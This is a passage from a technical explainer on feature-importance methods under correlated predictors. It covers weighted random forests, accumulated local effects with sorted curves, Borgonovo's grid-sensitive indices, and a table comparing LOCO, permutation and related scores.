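In the most revealing simulations, there were 100 features and the outcome was X1 + X2 plus noise. X1 and X2 had a correlation of 0.4 with each other and 0.8 with X3, which had no effect of its own. X3's correlation with X1 + X2 was 0.96, compared with 0.84 for X1 or X2 alone, so a tree that evaluates one feature at a time is more likely to split on X3. The weighted forests had a minimum effective share of 0.25.

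Ranking quality in the table is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 when every relevant feature ranks above every irrelevant one. The R² columns give the share of variance explained in new data with independent features.

| Features | Cases | Ranking, standard | Ranking, weighted | R², standard | R², weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | 500 | 0.417 | 0.547 | 0.315 | 0.516 |
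| Continuous | 5,000 | 0.417 | 0.656 | 0.445 | 0.668 |
| Three-valued | 500 | 0.417 | 0.417 | 0.265 | 0.358 |
| Three-valued | 5,000 | 0.417 | 0.999 | 0.600 | 0.787 |

Ranking X3 first, followed by X1 and X2, gives a value of 0.417, so the standard forest must have made this mistake in practically every run. More data did not help. Weighting almost completely solved the problem for three-valued features with 5,000 cases. With continuous features, X3 probably still ranked first in between a third and three fifths of the runs. The limit on the weights is a likely reason, since continuous features can produce extreme weights.

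In all the forest simulations, the two kinds of forest differed by at most 0.018 in R² on ordinary test data. When the relevant features were in separate correlated blocks, both kinds ranked them almost perfectly, so weighting could barely improve the rankings.

The results for neural networks were weaker. With 1,000 features, standard training already separated relevant from irrelevant features almost perfectly. Weighting raised the ranking quality from 0.970 to 0.983 for an outcome made of products. It slightly lowered accuracy for two additive outcomes, even on data with independent features, where it should have helped most. Fröhlich and colleagues did not tune the networks, which may partly explain the weaker results.

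None of these experiments used permutation importance. The forest scores add up how much each feature's splits reduce the variance, and the network scores measure how strongly the predictions respond to each feature. A forest that avoids splitting on X3 should also give X3 a lower permutation score, but shuffling would still create unusual combinations of feature values.

### Accumulating small changes

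Apley and Zhu introduced accumulated local effects in 2020 as a way to plot how a feature affects a model's predictions. The method works on a model that is already trained:

1. Divide the range of feature j into intervals that contain equal numbers of cases.
2. For each case, set feature j first to the upper end of its interval and then to the lower end, without changing the other features. The difference between the two predictions is the local effect.
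3. Average the local effects in each interval.
4. Add up the averages from left to right to obtain a curve.

The method might change a two-room flat of 40 square metres to one room or three, but never to nine. The variance of the curve over all cases is a simple importance score. In the running example, the curve for X1 is 5·X1 plus a constant, with a variance of 25, and the curve for X2 is flat. The calculation needs two predictions per case for each feature, and doesn't require refitting the model or modelling the feature.

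Averaging can hide interactions, however. If the outcome is X1·X2 and the two are independent with mean zero, raising X1 increases the prediction for half of the cases and decreases it for the other half, so the average curve is flat. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (December 2025) therefore skips the averaging and joins individual local effects into many curves. With 30 cases and five intervals, each interval has six local effects, which make six curves. The paper shifts the curves so they meet near the middle of the feature's range, then uses the variance over all of them as the importance score.

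The simplest rule sorts the local effects in each interval and joins those of the same rank across intervals, smallest to smallest and so on. This score is never below the simple score, and the two are equal exactly when the feature has no interactions. But sorting also makes random roughness in the model look like interactions, because one curve gets all the lowest values and another all the highest. In the paper, this sometimes happened with forests and boosted trees, but not noticeably with neural networks. An alternative rule joins cases with similar values of the other features, so much of the noise cancels.

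According to the paper, the rankings agree closely with those from marginal permutation and Shapley values when the model extrapolates well. When the model extrapolates badly, the rankings match the features' known importance more reliably and vary less between small samples.

### Two other indices and their dependence on the grid

Borgonovo and colleagues build two indices from the same local effects. The first is half the average of the squared local effects. The second divides each local effect by the width of its interval to get a slope, averages the squared slopes, and multiplies that average by the ratio of the feature's variance to the outcome's variance.

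The index based on squared local effects never adds up the changes across grid intervals, so it shrinks as the grid becomes finer. For a feature spread evenly between 0 and 1 with a coefficient of 1, the index is 0.005 with ten intervals and 0.00125 with twenty, while the halved permutation score is 0.083. In Hooker and Mentch's simulation, the index's values and ranking were far from the correct conditional ones. The formula alone can explain the small values, although Borgonovo and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to extrapolation.

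The slope-based index gave X1 and X2 the same importance as X3, X4 and X5, which have equal coefficients, even though X1 and X2 have a correlation of 0.9. In the running example, it gives 25/26 = 0.96 for X1 and 0 for X2. Slopes work poorly for trees. If a prediction jumps by 1 at a single point, halving the width of the interval around it doubles the slope there, so the index roughly doubles when the number of intervals doubles, while the variance of an accumulated curve hardly changes. Borgonovo and colleagues warn that both indices are sensitive to the grid.

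### What each method assumes where data are missing

The table below gives scores for X1 at a correlation of 0.8. LOCO and conditional permutation scores shrink as correlation increases. The other scores agree when the effect of X1 is linear and has no interactions, but they differ for other outcomes, even with the correct model and unlimited data. The slope-based index is shown before dividing by the variance of the outcome.

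| Score | Outcome 5·X1 | Outcome X1² | Outcome X1·X2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal permutation, halved | 25 | 2 | 1.64 |
| LOCO, or halved conditional permutation | 9 | 1.18 | 0.36 |
| Decorrelated LOCO | 25 | 2 | 1 |
| Normalised LOCO | 25 | 3.28 | 1 |
| Accumulated effects, sorted curves | 25 | 2 | 0.68 |
| Slope-based index | 25 | 4 | 1 |

Accumulated effects fall below decorrelated LOCO in the last column because X2 tends to rise with X1. A curve therefore combines local effects from cases with different values of X2 and does not describe what would happen if X2 stayed fixed.

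To judge how the number of rooms affects the price of a 40-square-metre flat, decorrelated LOCO needs a model that would correctly predict the price even if the flat had nine rooms. Weighting relies on the few small flats with unusually many rooms, and fails if there are none. Accumulated effects add the price difference between one and two rooms in small flats to the price difference between eight and nine rooms in large houses. The total is misleading unless an extra room is worth the same in homes of every size.

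When one column is an exact copy of another, such as X1 in metres and in feet, Verdinelli and Wasserman conclude that the importance of either column alone can't be determined, and that an infinitely wide confidence interval would be the right answer. The weights don't exist either, because no case has mismatched lengths. Accumulated effects still produce a number, but, like the marginal permutation score, it depends on how the model happens to split the effect of X1 between the two columns.
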